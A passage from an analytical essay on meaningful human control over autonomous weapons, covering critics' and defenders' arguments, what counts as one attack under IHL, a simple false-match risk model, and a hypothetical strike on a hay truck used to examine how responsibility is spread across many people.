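Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that without meaningful human control over a weapon, nobody can be meaningfully responsible or accountable. Amoroso and Tamburrini describe how responsibility could disappear after an unlawful strike. Suspicion might fall on the commander, the people overseeing the weapon, the manufacturer, the engineers and programmers, or the officials who reviewed it. Each could plead that their own part was limited, that the system was complex and that its behaviour on the battlefield was unpredictable. Spreading control over more people gives more of them this defence, although a court might still find one of them responsible.

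In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, the political theorist Schwarz is concerned more with whether anyone can still take responsibility than with whom a court could blame. Schwarz starts from Fischer and Ravizza, the same philosophers on whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven built their theory, but is much more pessimistic. In Schwarz's reading, people can take moral responsibility only if they see themselves as moral agents, know enough to foresee the likely outcome, and make the decision through a process that is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that people and machines can form such a process together. Schwarz doubts it, because people who work inside such a system come to reason in ways that suit it. On this view, an AI-enabled weapon is a network of sensors, software, screens and people rather than a neutral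 tool.

One obstacle is cognitive. People reason slowly and deliberately about hard moral choices and quickly and automatically about routine ones. When they work with computers, they often reason automatically and trust the computer's answer without looking for evidence against it. Training and experience might help, but frequent software updates change how the system behaves, so operators may never understand it accurately.

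Operators also know too little about the grounds for a machine's recommendation. If a human commander orders a killing that seems to reflect racial prejudice, the operator probably knows something about that commander's background and biases and can challenge the order. The operator may have no comparable knowledge of the data behind software's recommendation. Speed makes both problems worse. Phalanx completes its task within seconds. Even with more time, Schwarz thinks a prediction on a screen creates a sense of urgency and leads people to act when they should deliberate.

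Schwarz concludes that nobody can ensure that people using these weapons are able to exercise moral agency. As interfaces and system components come between people and a decision to kill, people find it harder to take responsibility for the decision and to feel its weight. In time, soldiers may lose the ability to make such decisions well.

Schwarz's argument seriously challenges the view that many small contributions add up to control. But it relies on existing research into how people use computers, and Schwarz does not test whether officers who share decisions about autonomous weapons feel less responsible than others. The argument also applies mainly to opaque software, and less to a munition that matches engine heat against a simple profile. It is a problem for other critics too, because most of the obstacles affect an operator who approves an attack at least as much as a planner, who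 usually has more time. Schwarz accepts this and doubts that a person in the loop is in control either. Schwarz still values meaningful human control as a legal concept, because it can preserve a minimum of human involvement and counter the belief that full autonomy is inevitable.

### The claim that a person must decide

The moral claim applies even if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a weapon distinguished soldiers from civilians better than any human could, and investigators could always find a responsible commander. Stop Killer Robots would still object to its use against people, because it holds that decisions to end human life are morally justifiable only if humans make them. It argues that no machine can recognise a human being as a human being or understand what it means to end a life. Amoroso and Tamburrini express a similar idea in terms of dignity, arguing that the people such a weapon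 attacks cannot appeal to the humanity they share with anyone on the other side. In a 2016 memorandum, Human Rights Watch called life-and-death determinations "a power previously reserved for humans".

Article 36 makes a related legal argument in *CCW meeting of experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2015), which describes IHL as "a human framework, addressed to humans" and denies that a machine's calculations are equivalent to human deliberation. The organisation's later *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* extends this reasoning to software that only recommends targets. It contends that such software, like autonomous weapons, threatens legal frameworks based on "moments of morally engaged human decision-making", and calls on states to stop using AI to recommend targets until they have agreed on rules. Article 36 evidently does not think that having an officer accept the recommendations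 is enough.

Stop Killer Robots thinks that governments are paying too little attention to reasons for human control beyond legal compliance. The Dutch peace organisation PAX delivered a statement for the campaign in September 2025, which it reproduced in *Machines should not decide on life and death* (2025). In the statement, the campaign said that requiring human control should not only serve compliance with existing law but also mark what states find ethically unacceptable. In *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), Stop Killer Robots warned that the broader importance of control "risks being downplayed" because the talks increasingly focus on legal compliance.

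The case for distributed control depends heavily on what human control is for, which is disputed. If people need control only to obtain lawful results, testing and planning can replace a later human decision whenever they produce equally good results, but no amount of testing can replace that decision if it matters in itself.

But the moral claim is hard to state in a form that covers only autonomous weapons. An artillery crew that shells an enemy position does not decide about each person the shells will kill, and hardly anyone would conclude that the gun decided. A defender can say that the commander of the loitering munition has likewise decided to kill whoever is in a matching vehicle. Critics could reply that the artillery crew chose the position, whereas the commander left it to software to choose the vehicle. That difference is real, but it returns critics to the question of how specific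 the human decision must be.

The campaign's position on vehicles is also hard to reconcile with the broadest version of the claim. Stop Killer Robots wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and it welcomed an attempt in the draft text to restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, which it says include tanks. If an autonomous weapon may select a tank and kill its crew, the campaign cannot be demanding a separate human decision about every death. The moral claim is clearest for weapons whose target profiles describe people, and it gives little reason to object to a gun that shoots down missiles.

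### Earlier measures as a supplement or a replacement

None of these critics rejects lifecycle measures as such. Roff and Moyes want control before, during and after the fighting. Amoroso and Tamburrini want a treaty to have separate sections on training, control by design and control in use, and deny only that training and design are a "panacea". Stop Killer Robots' *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2020) divides meaningful human control into decision-making, technological and operational components.

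In 2026 the campaigners asked for stronger lifecycle measures. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) urged states to turn all the provisions on preventing harm into legal duties, and said that a key component of meaningful human control is an adequate understanding of a weapon's effects in its context of use. It also cautioned that simulations can only indicate how simpler, deterministic weapons will behave, and that developers can reduce bias but not eliminate it. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) asked that the provisions on a weapon's lifecycle carry no less weight than the others.

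Human Rights Watch also wanted an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control. The draft text of the GGE on LAWS listed measures states should take to ensure human judgement and control, but Human Rights Watch objected that it did not make clear that weapons without such control should be prohibited. A ban would directly address substitution, because a state could no longer make up for missing control by strengthening other measures.

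The measures that campaigners want during an attack are fairly limited. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) asked states in September to retain four:

- a responsible chain of command, so that a human can assess compliance with legal obligations and ethical considerations
- limits on what the weapon may attack, where, for how long, how often and on what scale
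- a guarantee that the weapon cannot alter its own targets or the parameters of its mission, which must be left to humans
- the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon

People can make most of the decisions about an attack before launch. Human Rights Watch did not ask for a person to approve each strike, but it insisted on attaching the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the expert group's final report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, although Russia, the United States and others weakened the text.

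So the critics object to earlier measures only as a replacement, and many defenders can reply that they never proposed one. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2022) held that humans must keep control of these weapons at all stages of their life cycle. *Human–Machine Interfaces* (2022), from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, distinguishes control over the weapon's parameters, over the environment in which people use it, and through human-machine interaction during use. A government that accepts control at all stages cannot use good testing to excuse leaving out the operator. If officials do so anyway, they are misusing the idea, and a defender may fairly blame them rather than the idea.

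Trabucco can reply in this way because she regards operators as essential. Wood and Roorda do not insist that a person be involved during the attack, so they cannot use this reply and have to defend replacing the operator's decision with earlier ones. Their best argument is that a later decision is not always a better one. The pilot Ekelhof describes is the last person to act, but typically cannot see the target and relies on what others have established. The operator Schwarz describes may have seconds to review a recommendation without seeing the grounds for it. Roff and Moyes themselves deny that someone who presses a button without awareness is in control. If control depends on awareness, a planner who has studied an area for a month may have more control than an operator who sees it for a moment, and a rule that requires a person to act just before the strike may give that person control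 in name only.

Critics can accept all of this and still object that a supervisor might have seen the bus in time, whereas no planner could have known about it. Wood answers that the commander should have foreseen buses and limited the search accordingly. That is convincing for an empty stretch of sea, where a supervisor would probably learn nothing new after launch. It is much less convincing for ten kilometres of public road, unless the commander cuts the search so short that the munition may not find a carrier at all.

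## Whether a decision made in advance can cover a particular attack

When Wood answers that the commander should have foreseen the bus and limited the search, he assumes that a person can judge a strike before knowing which strike it will be. International humanitarian law (IHL) does not explicitly say whether a person may judge a strike this far in advance. The answer depends largely on how much fighting counts as one attack and how well the person can foresee what the weapon will encounter.

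### Who has to take precautions

Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions places the main duties of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Moyes, writing for the organisation Article 36 in 2016, takes these to be humans. He argues that the commander, not the machine, applies the law when judging whether a planned attack is lawful, and that a machine firing at heat patterns typical of armoured vehicles is carrying out a process the commander anticipated in that judgement.

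The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2021) found that states and experts disagree over whether only humans can carry out these rules or a machine might carry out some or all of them. This dispute matters less here because Wood also denies that weapons make decisions. He and Moyes both expect a human to make the judgement, but they disagree about when.

The words "plan or decide upon" partly support the case for distributed control, since a planner may finish work days before the launch. But they refer to planning an attack, which neither an engineer who wrote a target profile five years earlier nor the official who approved the weapon for service did. Their work gives the planner facts to rely on, such as how often the sensors misidentify a truck as a troop carrier, but on this wording someone who knows about the actual operation still has to judge it. The ICRC expects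 commanders and planners to keep collecting and analysing information up to the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack.

The ICRC's *Autonomous control is human control*, a blog post and not a statement of the organisation's position, argues that commanders can in some circumstances meet part of their duty to take precautions by relying on the weapon itself, though other cases may require a good deal of direct human involvement. According to the ICRC's stricter position paper, a mechanism that switches the weapon off, or a fuse that responds to sensors, does not by itself amount to taking all feasible precautions. The ICRC adds that if the commander could have used a munition that a person can call off, and this would have reduced the harm to civilians, the law may require that munition. A commander therefore cannot excuse a strike just by showing that the chosen weapon was too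 fast for anyone to stop.

### What counts as one attack

The Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence", which leaves open how many such acts make up one attack. In *The Scope of an Autonomous Attack*, Kwik (2024) thinks this gap is underrated and holds back both legal theory and diplomacy.

The Asser Institute (2024), the Dutch research institute where Kwik works, gives the example of a commander who uses an autonomous weapon twice in one day. At noon it fires seven shots at the four tanks of a platoon. At three o'clock it fires six shots at four tanks guarding a city's main routes. The commander has launched thirteen attacks if each shot counts as an attack, eight if each target does, and two if each activation does. Kwik's method gives five. The institute doesn't explain this figure, but he probably counts one attack on the platoon,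 because its tanks were together, and four on the tanks guarding separate routes.

How attacks are counted affects who has to make the legal judgement. If every shot were a separate attack that began when the weapon fired, nobody would be able to make that judgement, and Kwik concludes that counting each shot would rule out autonomous weapons. The ICRC avoids this result by treating each attack as starting when a commander activates the weapon, so the commander makes the judgement. It cites the amended mines protocol of 1996, which applies several rules about attacks from the moment somebody lays a mine.

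If a whole mission counts as one attack, the commander and the mission planners judge its overall effect once, and unlawful strikes may be approved along with useful ones, as Moyes warned. If a whole campaign counted as one attack, the judgement would fall to senior staff, who choose broad sets of targets and know almost nothing about conditions on a particular road.

States already disagree about how to assess military advantage when judging proportionality. Australia, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and several others count the advantage of the attack as a whole, not of its isolated parts. The ICRC accepts this for strikes that belong together, as long as the whole is a finite event with defined limits. For example, a force might send loitering weapons against several radars as part of an attack on the enemy's air-defence system. Destroying one radar may bring a greater advantage because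 the others will be destroyed too, and the commander can take that into account. Four troop carriers that happen to turn up during a two-hour search have no such connection, so the advantage of destroying each has to justify the harm expected from that strike.

Moyes's argument for human judgement over each attack relies on the rule that an attack must be directed at a specific military objective. This is a weak point because "any carrier of this model on this road" may or may not be specific enough. SIPRI (2023) lists the meaning of "specific military objective" among the issues that need clarifying for weapons with preprogrammed target profiles.

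Kwik prefers to group strikes by how close they are in time and space. His method also indicates how often the commander has to verify the targets again or consider cancelling. That is probably the most useful thing a definition of "attack" can do, because it ties the next human judgement to a change in the situation. But closeness depends on context, and armed forces that apply the test themselves will be tempted to read it broadly, as Moyes feared.

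### Mines, cruise missiles and defensive guns

Defenders of distributed control point out that people have always used weapons they could not correct after release. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) compares two archers. The expert senses the changing wind and shoots during a lull, while the novice shoots without considering the wind or the limits of their skill. Neither can correct the arrow once it has left the bow, but Devitt regards only the expert as in meaningful control.

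Devitt then imagines an arrow that steers itself back to the course a human set, and compares it with a Tomahawk cruise missile. Such a weapon acts in line with human intent, even though no human controls its flight. After the launch, a child may walk into the target building and be killed. Devitt writes that for most of the history of long-range weapons, people have accepted such a death as terrible but not immoral, because those who fired did the best they could with what they knew.

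Devitt also says that control over a projectile depends on how long it takes to arrive and what might change in the meantime. Critics can base their reply on this point, because the older weapons differ greatly in how much their users can foresee.

A cruise missile may fly for a long time, but somebody has already chosen the building it will hit. Planners can find out who uses the building and when, and time the strike accordingly. They can do the same for the compound that Ekelhof's pilot bombs without seeing it. The commander of the loitering munition cannot study the target's surroundings beforehand, because the carrier could be anywhere along ten kilometres of road.

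Defensive guns are a better comparison, since nobody picks the particular missile that a ship's gun shoots down. But the gun covers a small area around the ship and responds to objects that approach like missiles, which very few civilian objects do. Its crew can leave it on for hours in open water without much change in what it is likely to hit.

Landmines are even closer to the munition on the road. The person who lays a mine does not know who or what will set it off, or when, and it can remain dangerous for years. For this reason, states have regulated mines more and more strictly. A 1907 convention required automatic contact mines at sea to become harmless once their users lost control of them. The 1996 protocol on landmines called for fencing, monitoring and limits on how long mines stay active. Most states decided that this was still not enough for mines triggered by people, and banned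 those in 1997. No similar ban covers anti-vehicle mines. The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions also allows weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition is designed to detect and engage a single target object and can destroy and deactivate itself.

Defenders can use this history to show that the law treats laying a mine as a human decision, even though nobody chooses the victim. It is weaker support for the claim that such a decision is good enough, because states accepted anti-vehicle mines only with limits, and most gave up anti-personnel mines.

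### How the risk grows with area and time

An illustrative example with assumed numbers shows how much the limits on a mission can matter. Suppose that objects which wrongly match the target profile, such as civilian trucks that the munition would take for troop carriers, appear at an average rate of *r* per square kilometre per hour. If the munition searches *A* square kilometres for *T* hours, the average number of false matches is *rAT*, and the chance of at least one is

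1 − exp(−*rAT*).

This result comes from dividing the search into many tiny patches of ground and short moments of time, each with a very small chance of containing a false match. Multiplying the chances that each contains none gives exp(−*rAT*). The multiplication is valid only if false matches appear independently, so that one truck makes another neither more nor less likely. The formula also requires the rate to be the same throughout the search.

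With *r* set at 0.001, the results are:

| Area | Time | Average number of false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km² | 6 minutes | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100 km² | 1 hour | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 100 km² | 10 hours | 1 | 63% |
| 10 km² | 10 hours | 0.1 | 9.5% |

The design, legal review and approval are the same in every row, so an official who knew only these could not tell the mission with a 1% risk from the one with a 63% risk.

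The rate depends on the traffic as well as the weapon. Suppose one civilian truck per square kilometre appears every hour and the munition mistakes one truck in a thousand for a carrier. The rate is then 0.001 errors per square kilometre per hour. With twenty times as much traffic, the same munition has a rate of 0.02, and the risk in a six-minute search of 100 square kilometres rises from 1% to 18%. Testers can measure the errors per truck, at least in the conditions they have tried, but planners have to find out how much traffic there is. Designers still control part of the risk, because a sensor that made a tenth as many errors would reduce it as much as searching for a tenth of the time.

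Short missions may protect civilians less than they seem to. Suppose the commander replaces the ten-hour search with a hundred six-minute searches and approves each one without learning anything new. The risk in each search is 1%, but the chance of at least one false match across all of them is still 63%. Counting them as a hundred attacks with a hundred human decisions does not lower that chance. The decisions help only if somebody looks at the area again before each search and is prepared to call it off.

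A shorter search also lowers the munition's chance of finding a real carrier. If carriers appear at random and ten times as often as false matches, about one match in eleven will be false, however long the search lasts. The commander can reduce the proportion of false matches by sending the munition where reconnaissance has just seen a carrier, or by choosing an area that civilian trucks do not use.

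The formula assumes that false matches occur independently, which real traffic often violates. Refugees, for instance, often travel in columns. If false matches always came in groups of ten at the same average rate, the chance of meeting any in ten hours would fall from 63% to 9.5%, but a weapon able to strike repeatedly might then hit all ten. An enemy may also disguise civilian vehicles as military ones. The formula counts only mistaken targets, so it leaves out the risk that a bus will be beside a real carrier or that soldiers will have climbed out to surrender. Tests of the sensor cannot show how often either will happen.

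### Effects the user must be able to anticipate

The ICRC says commanders must be able to predict a weapon's effects with reasonable certainty and limit them as IHL requires, but need not know which object it will hit. If a weapon's design makes it impossible to predict or limit its effects in this way in normal use, the ICRC considers the weapon indiscriminate by nature. A weapon that passes this test may still be unlawful to use in a particular attack if the user cannot understand, predict and explain what it will do there. The ICRC compares such use to firing blind. It would also consider an attack indiscriminate if the user activated a weapon without knowing whether anything other than enemy military vehicles could trigger it. Presumably the attack would be unlawful even if the weapon happened to hit only military vehicles.

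The user therefore needs to know a lot about the sensors, including how darkness, weather and enemy deception affect them. The ICRC gives the example of precision-guided weapons that do not select their own targets. A commander has to know whether such a weapon is guided by satellite signals or by laser, because an enemy can falsify the signals or block the laser with smoke.

In August 2026, the ICRC urged the CCW expert group to keep a ban on using these weapons where their effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited. It gave no figure for how much uncertainty is acceptable. In the example above, a commander could hardly deny expecting a false match when the chance was 63%, but lawyers could reasonably disagree about a 1% chance, especially if a mistake might kill many people.

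The ICRC's December 2025 paper proposes limiting targets to military objectives by nature, such as tanks and warships, because their legal status will probably stay the same between activation and strike. By contrast, a hotel that houses troops becomes a civilian object again when they leave, and a bridge may be a military objective only because the enemy is about to cross it, which no sensor can detect. In its August paper, the ICRC asked states to restore this limit, which had been dropped from the draft text.

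Attacks on people are the hardest to decide in advance, because a soldier's status can change within seconds and there is no agreed way to surrender. Some states take a white flag to mean surrender, while others think it shows only a wish to talk. In sensor data, a soldier laying down a rifle may look much like one about to raise it. The ICRC therefore wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. It also warns that large-scale use of weapons that cannot recognise surrender or injury could amount to denying quarter, which means fighting so as to leave no survivors.

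Limits on duration and area are instead meant to keep the commander's judgement from becoming outdated as events unfold. Moyes adds that the commander's aims may change after launch. Limiting the number of strikes leaves fewer possible outcomes to assess, and keeping the weapon away from civilians removes much of the uncertainty about proportionality. The ICRC regards cities as especially difficult, partly because damage to essential services can harm people far from the strike.

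### What people can settle before launch

Before launch, people can establish the facts about the munition, the limits of its search and the carrier's military status, but they cannot know what will be happening around the carrier when it is struck. They also cannot be sure how much military advantage the strike will bring. If the carrier's unit has withdrawn from the battle, the carrier is still a military vehicle, but destroying it may achieve very little.

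Limits on use leave these unknowns in place but make it less likely that something important will change. If the risk is small enough, a decision at activation may be nearly as well informed as one made just before the strike. For this reason, Wood and the ICRC both recommend narrow limits on area and time, and both exclude weapons that keep learning after activation. The ICRC also wants a person to be able to supervise and deactivate the weapon to the maximum extent feasible. Where this is not feasible, it would accept an effective mechanism for self-destruction or self-neutralisation. So if a commander launched a munition to operate for ten minutes against warships in an otherwise empty stretch of sea, the ICRC and Wood might both accept the attack without anyone supervising the weapon.

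The ICRC and Wood still differ over places where civilians are present. The ICRC would prohibit autonomous weapons there, whereas Wood could accept one if its user understood the risk and took enough precautions. They would probably disagree about the loitering munition on the road unless troops had first closed the road to civilian traffic.

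## Whether anyone remains responsible when control is shared by many

If the army leaves the road open and the munition kills a civilian truck driver, people will ask who is responsible. Defenders of distributed control say that many people controlled the weapon, so responsibility may be spread as widely. Stop Killer Robots, by contrast, says responsibility depends on meaningful human control. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory, control also depends on responsibility, so if nobody can answer for a weapon, it was never under control, however many people worked on it.

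### The problem of many hands

Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, describes how it arises in large organisations, where so many people contribute to a decision in so many ways that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the result. The people who know about a defect may not be the ones with the power to correct it.

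The problem also arises without machines. Thompson's examples include the Gulf oil spill and the failure to prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001. *The Problem of Many Hands* (van de Poel, Nihlén Fahlquist and colleagues, 2011) uses climate change as its example and defines the problem as a gap in the distribution of responsibility. Software tends to involve even more people. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) draws on Nissenbaum's point that nobody in a software company makes all the development decisions. Separate groups write separate parts, and the product often relies on code from elsewhere. The single engineer in the case below therefore stands for many people.

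### A strike that nobody could foresee

In a hypothetical case with assumed numbers, a company tests the munition's software on ten thousand passes by civilian trucks, and the software mistakes a truck for a troop carrier ten times. Five of these errors come from the hundred passes by trucks with tall loads. The engineer who ran the tests knows the overall error rate, one in a thousand, and the rate for tall loads, one in twenty, but doesn't know where the army will use the munition. The company's data sheet gives only the overall rate.

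A legal reviewer approves the munition for open desert, where civilian traffic is rare. Two years later the army moves it to a farming region, and nobody tells the reviewer. A planner there knows that forty trucks piled high with hay will use the road during the munition's two-hour search, but knows its error rate only from the data sheet. The commander reads the plan, sees that the munition has passed its review, and activates it.

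The planner uses the data sheet to calculate the chance of at least one false match as 1 − 0.999⁴⁰, or about 4%. With the engineer's figure for tall loads, the chance is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. Both calculations assume that the errors are independent and that no real carrier turns up first. The commander accepts the 4% risk, and the munition hits a hay truck.

The 87% follows from the engineer's figure and the planner's traffic count together, but not from either alone. Logicians call this distributed knowledge. A group has it when the facts its members know, taken together, imply a conclusion, even if no member can draw it. Involving more people can add to a group's distributed knowledge without adding to what any one of them knows.

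The tracing condition requires one person to understand both the system and their own responsibility, and none of the four people involved meets it. The engineer understands the software but knows nothing about the road, and assumes that whoever launches the munition will answer for it. The reviewer understood and took responsibility for a different use. The planner knows the road but is badly wrong about the munition. The commander accepts responsibility but shares the planner's mistake.

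The tracing condition has to require an understanding of the weapon in the place where people use it. If "the system" meant just the software, the engineer could meet the condition simply by feeling more responsible. The munition would then count as traceable although nobody could have foreseen the strike, which would make the condition almost worthless. On the stricter reading, the munition is uncontrolled under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory, which is the correct result. The case is a problem for the looser view that many people's contributions add up to control even if nobody puts them together.

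### When ignorance is an excuse

Thompson holds people responsible for an outcome if they helped to cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. All four people helped to cause the driver's death and none acted under compulsion, so ignorance is their only possible excuse. Thompson accepts that excuse only if the ignorance was neither deliberate nor negligent. Superiors can be responsible even if they did not foresee the particular mistake, provided they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. A commander who receives a weapon approved for the desert and uses it among farms should arguably have asked whether the tests covered farm traffic.

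*Responsibility Voids and Cooperation* similarly argues that a group uncertain about outside facts can cause harm for which nobody is responsible only if at least one member justifiably held a false belief. The planner's belief in the lower error rate was justified if the army had taught planners to rely on data sheets, but not if the sheet carried a warning about loaded trucks. Either way, an investigator would also want to know who left the higher figure off the sheet.

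There is probably some blame to assign, but the faults are small compared with the harm. One person left out a line and another failed to ask a question. Thompson concedes that in large disasters the harm may exceed everything for which individuals, combined, can fairly answer. He recommends describing outcomes more narrowly. Investigators may be unable to name one person responsible for the death and still easily name the person responsible for omitting the error rate for tall loads.

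### Blame, crime, command and the state

Moral blame is only one kind of responsibility. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* says that people deserve blame for an event only if they had some ability to predict and control it. The people in this case had little of that ability. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* separates blame from accountability, which depends on whether anyone can trace and explain what happened. Investigators could reconstruct the whole sequence here from the test records, the plan and the munition's digital logs, so accountability could remain even if nobody deserved much blame.

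Criminal liability is harder to establish. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) explain in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a war crime requires a guilty mind as well as a prohibited act. The First Additional Protocol covers unlawful attacks that people commit "wilfully", which the ICRC takes to include recklessness (foreseeing a possible result and accepting it) but not ordinary negligence. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, requires intention, and lawyers disagree about whether accepting a foreseen risk can be enough. Failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, and the four people in the case were negligent at worst, so probably none of them committed a war crime under either treaty.

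The number of people involved would not prevent a conviction. *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes* lists several grounds on which courts can punish people who contribute to a crime, including joint perpetration, instigation, and aiding and abetting. The obstacle is that no one person had the guilty knowledge. If the planner had obtained the engineer's figure and the commander had launched the munition despite an 87% risk, a court applying the Protocol could probably convict the commander of recklessness. Keeping engineers and planners apart therefore makes an army's officers harder to prosecute, even if the army does not intend this.

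The legal doctrine of command responsibility makes superiors liable for crimes committed by their subordinates. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) lists three requirements: a relationship between superior and subordinate, actual or constructive knowledge of the crimes, and a failure to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. The legal scholar Alessandra Spadaro points out that the relationship must be between people and that controlling a weapon is a different kind of control. A subordinate must also have committed a crime, with all its elements present. In this case the planner may be the commander's subordinate but has committed no crime, and the munition is not a subordinate. The doctrine would apply if, for instance, the planner had deliberately sent the munition after farmers and the commander had known and done nothing.

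State responsibility is the form of responsibility best suited to control shared by many people. Bo and colleagues call it a collective form, suited to duties that many agents carry out at several stages. The state is responsible for the conduct of the reviewer, the planner and the commander, and the general rules do not require that any of them was at fault, although a particular rule may. A claimant must still show that the state broke a rule, and a mistaken strike alone does not prove that. The claimant could argue that the army failed to take a feasible precaution by not asking for the full test results. This seems a fairly strong argument, but the state might reply that a private company withheld them, and the company's conduct counts as the state's only in certain circumstances, such as when it acts on the state's instructions.

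A claim based only on an inadequate legal review would be much weaker. States have no agreed standard for reviews and do not have to publish the results. Other states rarely pursue such failures unless a more basic violation has injured them.

Bo and colleagues also report that lawyers disagree about who must make the legal judgements behind an attack. Some think IHL requires one person, such as the commander, to make them all, while others think several people may share them. On the first view, the army's mistake was to leave the commander uninformed. On the second, someone still has to check that the separate judgements fit together, and in this case nobody had that job.

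### Assigning duties in advance

Thompson would make particular people responsible in advance for correcting an organisation's defects. After a failure, investigators would separate these defects from individual errors, then name people to watch for such defects and correct them. If those people neglect their duty, it is clear whom to blame, even if many people contributed to the next disaster. Thompson calls this "prospective design responsibility". He wants new posts for it rather than extra duties for existing staff, and admits that this involves even more people.

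In the farming region, the army could appoint an officer to compare the conditions in which a weapon was tested with those in which planners want to use it, and let that officer forbid a launch. The officer would ask the engineer about loaded trucks, learn of the 87% risk and stop the mission. If the officer knew of the risk but allowed the launch and accepted responsibility for it, the tracing condition would be met. An officer who never asked would clearly be at fault, but only for negligence, so the army would have to rely on its own disciplinary rules.

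Such officers need to be independent and well informed, but Thompson notes that these aims can conflict because overseers learn much of what they know from friendly colleagues. They also need a standard to apply. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reported in 2026 that Australia's main targeting doctrine did not yet settle what standard soldiers must meet when a recommendation comes from AI. This example concerns advice and not autonomous weapons, but it shows that an army can adopt general principles without telling soldiers what those principles require.

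### Holding the organisation responsible

Another reply is that the army is responsible even if nobody in it is. The definition of the problem quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* assumes this, since it describes cases in which a collective is morally responsible for an outcome but none of its members is. Thompson agrees that authorities can usefully fine or condemn an organisation, whether or not it is a moral agent. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), which covers liability for software agents, suggests dividing liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. By that test, the company and the state would owe the driver's family most of the compensation, and the planner would owe very little.

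Thompson objects to holding only organisations responsible. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September chose not to blame individuals, and one of its chairs later said that a list of culprits would have broken up the commission. Thompson thinks this choice made its report less useful as a guide for later decision-makers. Likewise, an inquiry that blamed the army as a whole for the hay truck might never find out who removed the figure for tall loads, or why.

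The organisation's responsibility also cannot satisfy the tracing condition, which only a person can meet. A state may owe compensation for a strike that nobody controlled, so offering to pay for the damage does not prove that the state had control. For the same reason, Stop Killer Robots goes too far if it means that all accountability disappears without human control.

### Recording who accepted the risk

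Devitt modelled advance control directives on the documents in which patients state which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer decide. The commander works through possible situations in simulation with lawyers, technical experts and operational staff, then signs a directive that governs the weapon while it is out of contact. The directive describes the weapon's capabilities and weaknesses, the terrain and weather, the permitted missions and the commander's attitude to risk. It separates functions the manufacturer designed from behaviour the commander authorises.

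Preparing a directive could have brought the engineer and the planner together before the launch. If the directive had recorded both the error rate for tall loads and the traffic count, the signature would have been evidence that the commander knowingly accepted an 87% risk. This would have restored the individual responsibility that was lost when the knowledge was divided. If the drafters had only copied the data sheet, the signature would have shown only that the commander accepted a 4% risk. Devitt says that commanders who are given partial information to suit somebody's agenda cannot be morally responsible for what they authorise.

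Devitt expects the officer who signs the directive to know the weapon intimately, while senior leaders rely on a summary. But a higher commander might accept ultimate responsibility for using the weapon. The summary could easily leave out a detail about hay, as the data sheet did.

Devitt cites extensive evidence that advance care directives, the medical precedent, have failed to improve the outcomes that matter, partly because patients' conditions change quickly and few discussions cover enough possibilities. Devitt replies that people can restrict a machine's functions and that the machine won't revise the agreement. Planners can therefore anticipate the munition's behaviour more easily, but the traffic is still as hard to predict.

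### Blaming the last person in the chain

A signed directive also gives investigators someone convenient to blame. Devitt borrows the term "moral crumple zone" from the researcher Elish for a person who absorbs the blame when a complex system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Devitt calls soldiers in this position "cooked apples". They are sane and mean well, but their reduced role in the system leaves them without the awareness and ability to act that responsibility requires.

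Suppose a supervisor had been watching the munition's video and had three seconds to call off the strike on the hay truck. An inquiry might examine only the supervisor's conduct, because the supervisor was the last person who could have saved the driver. Thompson distinguishes one cause among many from the cause we single out for blame, and thinks the choice depends partly on what we expect of people in each role. Being last is not reason enough to single out the supervisor. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, adds that focusing on the human at the end of the process draws attention from earlier stages, such as preparing the data. The supervisor could still be at legal risk, because Bo and colleagues report that lawyers have not settled whether failing to abort an unlawful attack can be a war crime.

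However, operators may not always take all the blame. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), a study of how the public reacts to harm caused by algorithms, found that people placed a large share of the blame on both developers and users in every scenario. But military investigators, unlike the public, may be under pressure to protect a weapons programme or a superior.

Giving one officer the duty to check a weapon, or to sign for it, could therefore make blame fairer or less fair. Blame would be fairer if the officer had the engineer's full results, time to study them and the authority to refuse. It would be less fair if the army gave the officer only the data sheet and ten minutes to sign. Investigators could then name someone responsible, but that officer would have been no more able than the planner to foresee the driver's death.

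## Whether a person who approves each attack is really in control

After the strike on the hay truck, the army might change the munition so that it sends an operator a picture of each vehicle and waits for approval. This goes further than most critics ask, since neither Human Rights Watch nor Roff and Moyes demand approval of every strike. But defenders of distributed control can answer that the operator's approval may provide no more real control than a design review. If the screen shows only a blurred shape labelled "troop carrier" and twenty other requests are waiting, the operator may know hardly more about the road than the official who reviewed the design. Requiring approval at the moment of attack helps only if the operator can tell a good request from a bad one.

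### How an approval can become empty

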